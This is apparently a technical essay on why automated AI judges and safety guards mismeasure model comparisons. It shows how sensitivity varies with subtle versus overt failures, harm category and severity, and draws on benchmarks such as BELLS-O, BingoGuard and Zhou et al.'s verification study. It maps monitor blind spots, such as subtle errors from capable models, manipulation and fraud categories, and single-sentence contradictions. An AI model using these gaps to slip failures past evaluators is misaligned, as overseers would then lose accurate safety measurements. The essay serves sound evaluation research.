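Models A and B have equal failure rates but different mixes of failures. Suppose the testers also compare A with a third model, C, which fails on 20% of outputs but has the same mix as A. The judge's sensitivity is 0.84 on both, so there is no spectrum effect between them. The comparison is still distorted. C's flagged rate is 18.4%, and the models' flagged rates differ by 8.2 points, although their failure rates differ by 10.

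This time the distortion is only the ordinary shrinkage that the Rogan–Gladen formula was designed to correct. Per 1,000 outputs, the judge misses 32 of C's failures and adds only 16 false alarms. Applying the formula with a shared sensitivity of 0.84 recovers both models' true failure rates exactly. A distorted comparison therefore doesn't prove a spectrum effect by itself.

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss more of one model's failures than the other's. In the comparison of A and B, the judge agrees with the experts on 95% of outputs, because most outputs are acceptable and it gets nearly all of those right. If each model failed on only 1% of its outputs, agreement would rise to about 98%, but the judge would still miss almost half of B's failures.

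Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a similar problem in real data, though between prompts rather than models. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims in their answers. On 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916 (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct). But its false-positive rate ranged from 1 in 38 under one prompt to 7 in 21 under another. These samples are small, and a statistical test did not rule out equal underlying rates.

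A larger check on 300 matched cases is more convincing. The automatic scores showed 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a follow-up prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. The reference labels showed a difference of 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer therefore overstated the effect by 7.0 points relative to the reference labels (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). The reference labels came from another LLM, so the result shows that two automatic methods disagree but is weaker evidence about which is right.

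### Why hiding the model's name doesn't help

Hiding model names can prevent favouritism, but the judge in the example never used them, so the gap in sensitivity would stay the same.

Crayton's scorer shows how a system could produce such a gap without information about which model wrote each response. It applied fixed rules first and sent ambiguous responses to an LLM judge. In a separate sample that Crayton had weighted towards difficult cases, 48% of responses went to the LLM judge. F1 was 0.55 on those and 0.76 on the rest. Crayton warns that this doesn't show that the LLM judge is worse than the rules, since it received the harder cases. But a model with more ambiguous failures would have more of its responses in the group the scorer judges less accurately.

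*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) discusses a similar problem with algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. If a court detains everyone above the same level of risk, and risk is distributed differently in two groups, the groups' error rates will generally differ too. An AI judge that flags whatever looks bad enough has much the same problem. Overt failures are well past its threshold, but many subtle ones fall short of it, so the judge more often misses failures by the model whose failures are subtler.

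Removing group identity can even introduce errors. The paper's example is COMPAS, a risk score used in Broward County, Florida, that ignored gender. Among defendants with a score of seven, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. By analogy, a judge told that B's failures were mostly subtle could examine B's outputs more closely and might catch more failures. But it would no longer be source-neutral, and it might raise more false alarms on B.

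The analogy is limited because the two fields have different aims. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that unequal error rates are a poor measure of whether a decision rule is fair, since they can arise when everyone faces the same standard. This argument reasonably defends the judge in the example, which treats A's and B's outputs alike. But it doesn't justify the ranking, because testers want to know how often each model fails, and unequal sensitivity makes that comparison wrong even if the judge is fair.

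## Subtle failures and the models that produce them

In the example of models A and B, the judge caught 95% of overt failures and 40% of subtle ones. Those figures were hypothetical, but experiments with real judges have found gaps of a similar size. There is also evidence that more capable models produce more of the failures that judges miss.

### What makes a failure subtle

A failure is subtle if it is hard to recognise from the output. Subtlety is separate from severity, which is how much harm the failure does, since a slightly wrong drug dose can be both subtle and deadly. It is also separate from the difficulty of the task, since a model can fail at a very hard problem in an obvious way, such as by contradicting itself, or get an easy one wrong in a way that few readers would notice.

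It helps to think of a failure's subtlety as its probability of getting past the judge. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026), a theoretical paper about checking the same answer several times, gives each wrong answer its own such probability. This is in effect the mixture formula with a separate stratum for every failure.

It also explains why judging an output repeatedly helps less than testers might expect. In one of Han's examples, a judge misses 30% of failures on the first reading. The missed failures tend to be the subtle ones, so with the spread of subtlety that Han assumes, a second reading misses 51% of them, and a third misses 62% of those still left. If every failure were equally hard to spot, each of these later readings would miss only 30% of the remaining failures.

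The same failure can be subtle for one judge and obvious to another, depending on what each knows and can look up. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested this with 2,526 bibliography entries, some real and some containing one of 14 types of false citation. Without search tools, GPT-5.1 flagged every entry with a nonexistent venue or placeholder authors, but only 58% of those whose title differed from a real paper's by a word or two, and 45% of those that gave a real paper someone else's authors. These two types were the hardest for almost every model, probably because nothing looks wrong to a judge that doesn't know the exact reference. When GPT-5.1 could search bibliographic databases, its overall sensitivity rose from 84% to 97%, but it also wrongly flagged 48% of real references, up from 41%.

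The samples were small, with 26 to 76 entries of each type, so only the large differences between types are reliable.

Kim and colleagues also ranked the types by how much work a person needs to check them, but the ranking doesn't match what was hard for the models. Realistic but wholly invented papers are in the group that is hardest for people to check, because ruling them out takes a search. Language models often flagged them because the papers were unfamiliar. Sorting failures by how subtle they seem to people may therefore produce strata that don't separate the failures a judge catches from those it misses. Defining subtle failures as the ones the judge misses wouldn't help, because its sensitivity to them would be zero by definition.

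### A threshold model

A simple model shows how subtlety affects a judge's error rates. Suppose the judge scores each output on how bad it looks and flags any that score above a threshold. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the mean is 2 for overt failures, 1 for subtle failures and −1 for acceptable outputs.

| | Threshold at 1 | Threshold at 0 |
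|---|---|---|
| Overt failures flagged | 84% | 98% |
| Subtle failures flagged | 50% | 84% |
| Gap in sensitivity (points) | 34 | 14 |
| Acceptable outputs flagged | 2.3% | 15.9% |

Lowering the threshold narrows the gap because many subtle failures scored just below the old threshold, while most overt ones were already above it. It also produces seven times as many false alarms.

Models A and B from the earlier example each fail on 10% of outputs, but 80% of A's failures are overt and 80% of B's are subtle. With the threshold at 1, the judge flags 9.8% of A's outputs and 7.7% of B's. With the threshold at 0, it flags 23.8% and 23.0%. Lowering the threshold shrinks the false difference between the models from about 2 points to less than 1, but both models now appear to fail more than twice as often as they do, and most of the flagged outputs are acceptable.

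A very high threshold also narrows the gap in sensitivity but makes the comparison worse. At a threshold of 3, the judge flags 16% of overt failures and 2% of subtle ones, again a gap of 14 points. It catches about 13% of A's failures and 5% of B's, with almost no false alarms, so A appears to fail more than two and a half times as often as B.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, report similar results from real judges. One test used answers based on a source text. Human annotators had marked any statement in the answers that the source contradicted or didn't support, and noted whether the problem was evident or subtle. Three of the four judges below are "decision models", which return a verdict and a probability without any written reasoning. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, is a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

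| Judge | Evident failures flagged | Subtle failures flagged | Acceptable answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's decision model | 71% | 42% | 3% |
| Jev | 82% | 55% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 97% | 70% |

The judges with more false alarms have smaller gaps. GPT-6 Luna flags evident and subtle failures at almost the same rate, but only because it flags nearly everything. The four judges differ in ability as well as threshold, and just 77 answers had only subtle failures. Still, if the scores are normally distributed, as in the model above, evident and subtle failures are about 0.8 standard deviations apart for each of the first three judges. Different thresholds could therefore explain most of the narrowing among those three.

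A better judge would catch more subtle failures without raising more false alarms. A judge can also catch more failures just by rejecting more answers, so testers need to look at both error rates. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell a better judge from a stricter one. Small models missed errors in proofs more often than frontier models did, by 13.3 percentage points on average, while their false-positive rates differed by only 1.1 points. With a stricter prompt, most models missed almost no errors. But the datasets didn't record where the errors were, so the results don't show whether the judges had found them or had simply rejected most proofs.

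### Wrong answers from more capable models

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough evidence that subtle failures make up a larger share of some models' failures than of others'. The study used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model made 64 attempts at each of 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems that required reasoning about text. All 15 models then judged a sample of these answers, including their own. They wrote out their reasoning and ruled each answer correct or incorrect without seeing the true solution.

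Weak models get many easy problems wrong, while strong ones fail mostly on hard problems, so a direct comparison would have been misleading. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured sensitivity only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. For each problem, they randomly drew one wrong answer per model, and they averaged the results over eight such draws.

Sensitivity fell sharply as the answering model became more capable. As the judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.

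The same trend appeared in all three subjects and with nearly every judge. Specificity changed much less. Most judges accepted more than 70% of correct answers from any model, and the share rose towards 100% for the strongest models.

The 17% figure may partly reflect the fact that the judge and the answering model are both Qwen models. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found that models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors, even when they aren't told who wrote them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that judging within a family also differs from judging across families. But a shared family is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because judges from other families showed it too.

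The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Using the same problems for both models doesn't make their mistakes comparable. Qwen3-32B's mistake on a problem could be its only wrong answer in 64, while Llama's could be the answer it nearly always gives. Zhou and colleagues also had to leave out problems that only the weaker model gets wrong, which an ordinary test would include.

The trend held with two other judging prompts, one of which told the judge to solve the problem before reading the answer. It also held with the much larger Qwen3-235B and with two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before giving a verdict.

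GPT-4o, the stronger judge, had an advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in catching wrong answers, but that advantage shrank as the answering model became more capable. On the text-reasoning problems, both judges caught fewer than half of the strongest model's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more of them than GPT-4o did.

### Why their mistakes are harder to see

Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak models tend to make mistakes that a judge can see without solving the problem. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the chance that two numbers chosen from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. The judge rejected the answer. Strong models more often make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, which produces a well-organised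 answer with a wrong conclusion.

To test this on a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for three kinds of surface error: contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and a missing final answer. The share of wrong answers with at least one such error fell as the models became more capable, which fits the explanation. But GPT-4.1-mini is itself an AI judge. If it overlooks contradictions in polished writing, it will undercount the surface errors of strong models, and the real decline will be smaller than the measured one.

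The number of errors in an answer probably matters too. In Liu and colleagues' test with source texts, Perplexity's model flagged 57% of answers with one unsupported passage, 81% of those with two and 96% of those with three or more. An independent 57% chance of catching each passage would give similar rates, 82% for two and 92% for three. A model that usually makes one mistake per answer would then be harder to catch than one that makes several, even if the mistakes were equally subtle. Capable models may well make only one mistake in most of their flawed answers, though Liu and colleagues didn't compare models on this.

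### Hard problems are a separate matter

Zhou and colleagues divided the problems into four groups according to how often the 15 models solved them. On harder problems, judges rejected correct answers more often, which lowered their specificity. Their sensitivity to errors showed no consistent trend across the groups.

The likely reason is that judges often work out their own solution and compare it with the answer. On a hard problem, that solution is more likely to be wrong, and a correct answer then looks wrong. In one case, GPT-4o worked out a probability of 1/5 and rejected the correct answer of 1/3. Among the hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections the researchers examined contained this kind of mistake.

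Making a benchmark harder may lead a judge to raise more false alarms without making the failures subtler. Testers who use difficulty as a stand-in for subtlety may therefore be wrong about where the judge makes errors.

The two reasoning models were exceptions, catching more errors on easy problems than on hard ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) also found that judges miss failures on problems beyond their own ability. It examined solutions to science problems that reach the right answer through a shortcut, such as finding a number by trial and error when the problem was meant to test analysis. Every step of such a solution can be correct, so looking for faulty steps isn't enough. Only about 42% of the solutions that a step-by-step checker flagged were real shortcuts. To tell whether a solution is a shortcut, a judge has to understand what the problem was testing, which seems to be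 harder when the judge couldn't have solved the problem itself.

### Do newer judges have the same weakness?

Zhou and colleagues tested models that are far behind the current frontier. Liu and colleagues' results are the closest thing to an update, because they include GPT-6 Sol as a judge and show how accuracy varied with the model that wrote the answer. But the answers came from older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B.

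| Judge | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's decision model | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| Jev | 66% | 82% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 66% | 62% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 80% | 78% | 81% |

The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 50% is no better than chance. Perplexity's model scored close to 50% on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the most capable models compared. If it flagged about 3% of their acceptable answers, as it did overall, it caught around 11% of their failures. By the same calculation, it caught about 73% of Llama 2's failures.

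GPT-6 Sol's accuracy hardly varied. This may mean that a judge's accuracy depends on how capable the answering model is relative to the judge. GPT-4's mistakes could be hard for a 27-billion-parameter judge to spot but fairly obvious to GPT-6 Sol. If so, the problem would return whenever frontier judges assess frontier models, which is what testers usually need them to do. Liu and colleagues' data can't settle this, because none of the answers came from a recent model.

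GPT-6 Sol does have trouble with some forms of failure. In another test, the judges looked for contradictions that researchers had planted in news stories, Wikipedia articles and fiction. GPT-6 Sol found 93% of the contradictions made by adding a sentence, but only 53% of those made by replacing one. Replacing a sentence may remove the statement that most plainly conflicts with the new one, so the judge has to find a less direct conflict elsewhere. When checking whether answers had followed their instructions, GPT-6 Sol caught 98% of those that broke three or more requirements and 76% of those that broke only one.

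### Failures spread over a conversation

Some failures are hard to see because no single message contains them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A built-in judge scored each test conversation, and human reviewers read the full transcripts to find what the judge had missed.

In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automated check had caught two of them. With so few problems, the 95% interval for the check's sensitivity runs from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects and the check caught none, so the upper limit for its sensitivity there is about 14%.

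Zhang and colleagues rated detection as "medium" for problems visible in a single turn, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language. They rated it lower for problems that only showed up across several turns, such as the agent adding an item the customer never ordered or losing track of which order the customer was confirming. The ratings are qualitative, so they don't give a sensitivity for each group.

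The judge's notes suggest that it could follow a conversation. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described a problem with the order or its confirmation. Such failures mostly span several turns. The judge could score only three things: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalised its replies. It filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice.

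None of the 220 conversations failed the check, because the final verdict didn't use the judge's scores. It registered a failure only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Much of the loss therefore came from the scoring rubric and how the company had connected the system. The ratings are thus weaker evidence than they seem that failures across several turns are harder for the judge to notice.

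If a rubric has no category for a certain kind of failure, the system will undercount the failures of whichever model fails that way most often. Poor perception would have the same effect, so the cause may not matter much when comparing models. A rubric is much easier to fix than poor perception, though, since the company could add the missing categories and connect the scores to the verdict.

The study also suggests that experts can miss subtle failures when labelling. Two people independently labelled 80 of the conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one labeller had missed a real defect. If experts overlook some of the subtlest failures, these are left out of the count of true failures, and the judge's sensitivity will look better than it is.

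### What this means for comparing models

If a judge misses a larger share of the stronger model's failures, it will exaggerate how much better that model is. Suppose a weaker model fails on 20% of problems and a stronger one on 10%, and the judge catches 68% of the weaker model's failures but only 17% of the stronger model's, the sensitivities in Zhou and colleagues' example. Ignoring false alarms, the judge would flag 13.6% of the weaker model's answers and 1.7% of the stronger model's. The ranking would be correct, but the weaker model would appear to fail eight times as often as the stronger one rather than twice as often.

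The danger is greater when the more capable model isn't more reliable. With those sensitivities, it could fail almost four times as often as the weaker model and still be flagged less often.

This is a tendency in the evidence so far, and it need not hold for every pair of models. GPT-6 Sol judged the answers of GPT-4 about as well as those of Llama 2. A capable model can still fail in obvious ways, for example by ignoring a required format. Zhou and colleagues also used only questions with a definite right answer, where a wrong answer from a strong model tends to resemble a correct one. Harmful outputs could follow the opposite pattern. A judge might miss the danger in a weak model's weapon instructions because they are too confused, but recognise it in a strong model's because they are clear and complete.

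## Harm category and severity as separate sources of difference

A judge can miss a failure that most readers would recognise at once, because its rules or training don't cover that kind of harm. So two models that fail equally often, in ways that are equally easy to spot, may be flagged at different rates, for example if one tends to write scams and the other violent threats. How much harm a failure would do can also affect how likely the judge is to flag it.

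### Category, severity and subtlety

A failure's harm category is the kind of harm it involves, such as fraud, self-harm or invasion of privacy. Its severity is how much harm it would do. Testers can build strata from either one, grouping failures by kind or by the amount of damage. Neither is the same as subtlety, and these invented examples show how severity and subtlety can part:

| | Overt | Subtle |
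|---|---|---|
| Severe | Step-by-step instructions for making a nerve agent | A wiring guide that swaps two terminals in one step, leaving a metal case live |
| Mild | A swear word in a reply to a child's homework question | A meeting summary that gets the date of a minor deadline wrong by a day |

A judge that reacts mainly to alarming language would catch the two failures on the left but miss the two on the right, one of which could kill someone.

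*MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark of harmful prompts that combine text and images, is designed to separate severity from subtlety. It disguises the same request to different degrees and gives every version the same severity score, because the underlying intent is the same. That reasoning works better for requests than for outputs. Vague instructions for a weapon are harder to recognise than detailed ones but also less useful to an attacker, so the less severe failures in real outputs may often be subtler.

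Testers also need to rate the severity of the response itself, because the prompt's severity is a poor predictor of it. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared the two and found that most responses were less severe than their prompts, while a small share were more severe.

### How much detection varies by category

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems for detecting misuse of AI models. Some were guards, models trained specifically to flag harmful content, and others were general-purpose models instructed to act as judges. Twenty-three of the systems judged model outputs, with 100 harmful outputs in each of ten categories and 300 harmless ones. The table gives the results for six of these systems.

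| Judge | Physical harm | Sexual content | Harmful manipulation | Integrity and quality | All ten categories | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 93% | 64% | 32% | 40% | 70% | 0.7% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 4 | 94% | 88% | 53% | 43% | 82% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 97% | 67% | 84% | 75% | 90% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 89% | 83% | 95% | 0.0% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B | 99% | 98% | 90% | 84% | 96% | 0.0% |
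| Mistral's Ministral 3B | 99% | 93% | 95% | 94% | 96% | 6.9% |

"Harmful manipulation" covers scams, phishing, psychological manipulation and misinformation. "Integrity and quality" covers plagiarism, fake credentials and spam. With 100 outputs per category, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 9 points, so the small differences in the last three rows may be due to chance. The 61-point gap between omni-moderation's best and worst categories is far too large to be due to chance.

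Suppose models D and E each fail on 10% of their outputs. Of D's failures, 80% involve physical harm and 20% harmful manipulation, and E's mix is the reverse. The mixture formula gives omni-moderation a sensitivity of 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.81 on D and 0.2 × 0.93 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.44 on E. The next table adds two stronger judges, under the assumption that each judge's false-positive rate is the same for both models.

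| Judge | Sensitivity, D | Sensitivity, E | Flagged rate, D | Flagged rate, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation | 81% | 44% | 8.7% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 97% | 92% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Ministral 3B | 98% | 96% | 16.0% | 15.8% |

With omni-moderation as the judge, D appears to fail 1.7 times as often as E. With Ministral 3B, the two models look almost the same, as they should. Even if one model's failures fell mostly in Ministral's best category (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, 100%) and the other's mostly in its worst (privacy, 93%), Ministral would detect 98.6% and 94.4% of them, respectively. But its false alarms push both flagged rates far above the true 10%. Qwen3Guard shows a slightly larger gap between the two models, but its flagged rates are much closer to the true rates.

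Judges are mostly weak in the same categories. Waibl and colleagues call a category a blind spot if a system's detection there is at least 20 points below its own average. They found nine blind spots on outputs, and eight were in harmful manipulation or in integrity and quality. The ninth was GPT-5 nano's weakness on sexual content, which could reverse a ranking. Suppose two models fail equally often, one with 80% of its failures in sexual content and 20% in harmful manipulation, and the other with the opposite mix. GPT-5 nano would catch 70% of the first model's failures and 81% of the second's, while Llama Guard 4 would catch 81% and 60%. The first model would therefore look safer under GPT-5 nano, and the second would look safer under Llama Guard 4.

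An uncensored version of a Mistral model wrote all the outputs in this test, and a second model paraphrased them. Because the same two models produced every output, a judge's preference for some models' writing can't easily explain the gaps between categories. However, Ministral may have recognised traces of a related model. It did suspiciously well in an early run on harmful prompts, some of them synthetic, and its score dropped from 97% to 94% after the researchers added the paraphrasing step. A later comparison with the non-synthetic prompts found no special advantage for Mistral models. The researchers couldn't repeat that check on the outputs because none of them were human-written, so Ministral's flat profile is a little less certain than Qwen3Guard's.

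The prompts behind these outputs were also unambiguous, and judges may do worse on less clear ones. Qwen3Guard caught all 100 outputs involving harm to minors. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) tested the same guard on responses that included answers to borderline requests. With its threshold set to flag no more than 5% of safe responses, it caught 43% of those that endangered children in non-sexual ways. The two categories aren't identical, since the first includes sexual exploitation, but the contrast is a good reason not to borrow a judge's category figures from a published benchmark. A category can contain both overt and subtle failures, and a judge's average for that category depends on how many of each the benchmark includes.

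### Why judges miss whole categories

Some guards have no rule against the harm in question. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) had three guards judge the same responses that five open models gave to harmful questions. The guards flagged similar shares of the responses overall, but there were large differences between categories.

| Share of responses flagged | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
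|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |

ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, applies four policies, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. None of them deals directly with fraud, which probably explains why ShieldGemma flagged almost nothing in that category. These are flag rates without expert labels, so they don't measure any guard's sensitivity. ShieldGemma's high rate for chemical weapons could come from better detection or from more false alarms. Still, a tester who checked only the totals would miss how little fraud ShieldGemma flagged.

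A benchmark's labels may also follow a different policy from the judge's. Ovalle and colleagues had two AI judges check the labels in ten public test sets against the researchers' own safety policy, and removed the roughly 16% of items where both judges found a conflict. Most of the removed items had been labelled harmful. On the remaining requests, the average F1 of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B guard rose from 0.69 to 0.86. Many of its apparent errors may therefore have been disagreements about what counts as harmful. The improvement probably overstates how many, because the filter would also have removed hard items that both AI judges got wrong.

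Judges without a detailed policy have to decide for themselves what counts as unsafe. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six general-purpose models whether responses were safe. One set of responses dealt with advice in regulated fields such as finance and with automated decisions about people, and the other with overt harms such as violence and self-harm. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. In English, alpha was −0.04 for advice and automated decisions and 0.60 for overt harms.

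In the first set, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 74% of the time, but alpha was near zero because most judges called almost everything safe and would often have agreed by chance. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that an AI model shouldn't give such advice at all. If two models differed in how readily they gave financial advice, the choice of judge could decide which one looked safer.

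The study has no expert labels, so it can't show whether Haiku or the other judges were right. The higher agreement on violence is also weak evidence of how well the judges would detect violent content. GPT-4o mini wrote all the responses and mostly refused the violent requests, so the judges were often just agreeing that a refusal is safe.

A written policy may not be enough if the judge had little training on a category. In the test by Ovalle and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash had the full policy in its prompt but caught only 42% of the non-sexual child-safety failures at the 5% limit. Iris, a guard trained on that policy's categories, caught 95%. Training is a likely reason for the gap, but the comparison favours Iris in two ways. Its developer, Reflection, also built the test, and the limit especially disadvantages models like GLM, whose scores cluster near 0 and 1, because raising the threshold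 discards many correct flags along with the false ones.

In other categories, the harmful intent is hidden. A phishing email works by looking like an ordinary email, so a judge has to infer what the writer wants from the reader. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) tested 20 AI judges on 2,123 real conversations with the companion chatbot Replika. All 20 had a precision below 80% for manipulation, meaning that more than a fifth of the conversations they labelled as manipulation were labelled wrongly. Only one judge had a precision that low for sexual behaviour. Ren and colleagues attribute the errors on manipulation to its implicit intent.

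That explanation is plausible, but precision is weak evidence for it. Precision doesn't count the manipulation that the judges missed, and it tends to be lower for rare categories even when a judge is equally good at them. Sexual behaviour made up about 48% of the conversations, while manipulation was comparatively rare. Where intent does explain the misses, the difference between categories is partly a difference in subtlety. An openly abusive message and a quiet attempt to make someone doubt their own memory could both count as manipulation, and a judge might catch only the first.

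### Detection by severity

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) sorts harmful responses into four levels of severity. For invasion of privacy, a level 1 response discusses the subject, level 2 gives general instructions, level 3 gives detailed ones, and level 4 gives instructions that someone could act on directly, with harm to groups as well as individuals. The test set has 988 responses with expert labels. The table shows the share of responses each judge flagged at each level.

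| Judge | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8.5% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 65.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| MD-Judge | 17.2% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7% | 69.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

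Detection rises steeply up to level 3 and then flattens. Both Llama Guards and WildGuard did slightly worse at level 4. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is because most of WildGuard's training data would fall into levels 3 and 4 under their definitions. That could explain why WildGuard misses so many mild failures, but it doesn't explain why level 3 would be easier than level 4, and the developers of the Llama Guards haven't published their training data. The drops may just be due to chance. If the levels were equal in size, each would have about 250 responses, and only Llama Guard 2's drop of almost 8 points would be close to statistical significance.

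The steep rise is well beyond chance, but severity may not cause all of it. The rubric also considers whether a response is graphic, openly endorses the harm or includes a warning. These features make a failure easier to recognise as well as more severe, so a level 4 response is usually also more overt than a level 1 response. To separate the two effects, testers would need severe failures that are hard to spot, like the wiring guide, and mild ones that are obvious.

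The responses were also synthetic, made by AI models that rewrote harmful answers to fit each level, and human annotators kept the ones that matched. Real failures may not fall into such distinct levels. People had trouble sorting even these responses consistently, with an alpha of 0.67 in a check of 200. The table also omits false alarms, so some judges may have scored well simply by flagging more responses.

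*FlexGuard* (2026) introduced a benchmark with 2,000 pairs of prompts and responses for testing judges of model outputs. Half of the pairs are benign, and human annotators sorted the rest into severity tiers from low to extreme. The benchmark tests judges at different levels of strictness, so a response in the low tier can count as a failure under a strict standard and as acceptable under a lenient one.

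### Which failures count

The results at level 1 depend heavily on the choice to count those responses as unsafe. Yin and colleagues note that other policies might treat them as safe. If so, a guard that flags only 10% of them may be applying its own policy correctly, in which case the other 90% are not missed failures.

One way to avoid the problem is to count only severe failures. In this invented example, models F and G differ in both their overall failure rates and their mixes of severity.

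| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% |
| True rate of all failures | 10% | 15% |
| True rate of severe failures (levels 3 and 4) | 7% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o's sensitivity to all failures | 81% | 57% |
| GPT-4o's sensitivity to severe failures | 93% | 93% |

The sensitivities come from GPT-4o's results in the *BingoGuard* test. Across all failures, GPT-4o's sensitivity differs by 24 points between the models. The spectrum effect disappears for severe failures because GPT-4o detects levels 3 and 4 equally well.

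But the tester is now asking a different question, so the answer changes even with a perfect judge. F fails less often than G overall (10% against 15%), but G has fewer severe failures (4.5% against 7%). Both rankings are correct. A company choosing a model for a children's website might care about every failure, while a government agency worried about weapons might care only about the severe ones. CEA, the blood test for bowel cancer, would have looked much better if doctors had wanted to find only advanced tumours, but a screening test needs to find the early ones.

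The judge also flags the same outputs under the new definition. Ignoring false alarms on harmless outputs, GPT-4o would flag 8.1% of F's outputs and 8.6% of G's. Many of these are mild failures, which now count as acceptable, so flagging them is a false alarm. These false alarms make up 4.3% of G's outputs and 1.6% of F's, so the spectrum effect now appears in the judge's specificity instead of its sensitivity. If the testers used the flagged rates to estimate severe failures, they would conclude that G was slightly worse, when its true rate is about a third lower than F's.

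To avoid this, the judge has to apply the new definition itself, which is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict. When Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to assign severity levels, its average F1 was 0.44 without examples and 0.54 with five. BingoGuard, which they trained for the task, reached 0.78. Raising the threshold on an ordinary guard is unlikely to be a good substitute for judging severity directly. Two of the guards they examined, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3, didn't assign steadily higher probabilities to "unsafe" as severity rose, so a higher threshold could miss some severe failures while still flagging milder ones.

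Testers therefore need to decide which failures count before they see the results, and give the judge the same definition as the experts. If they choose the cut-off afterwards, they could make either F or G look better while reporting only accurate numbers.

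## Acceptable outputs that look like failures

Acceptable outputs also vary in how easy they are to judge. A judge can easily clear a one-line refusal. A role-play that only looks violent is harder to clear, and so is a safe answer that explains why a chemical is dangerous, because it shares many words with a harmful answer. If one model writes more of these harder outputs than another, a source-neutral judge will raise more false alarms on it, even if the two models fail equally often.

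Near-misses are acceptable outputs that resemble failures in topic, wording or form. They correspond to the patients with inflamed bowels who tested positive for CEA. Patients like these are why Ransohoff and Feinstein wanted studies to include people whose conditions resemble the disease.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) similarly distinguishes two kinds of false positive in a guard that screens prompts. A "boundary" false positive is a legitimate request that shares its topic or vocabulary with a harmful one, such as a request for fraud-prevention training. A "baseline" false positive is an ordinary request that isn't close to any harm but has a surface feature, such as unusual formatting, that the guard associates with harm.

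### The mixture formula for specificity

A judge's false-positive rate on a model is a weighted average, just as its sensitivity is. The weights are the shares of the model's acceptable outputs that fall in each stratum:

false-positive rate on a model = sum over strata of (share of the model's acceptable outputs in the stratum × false-positive rate in the stratum)

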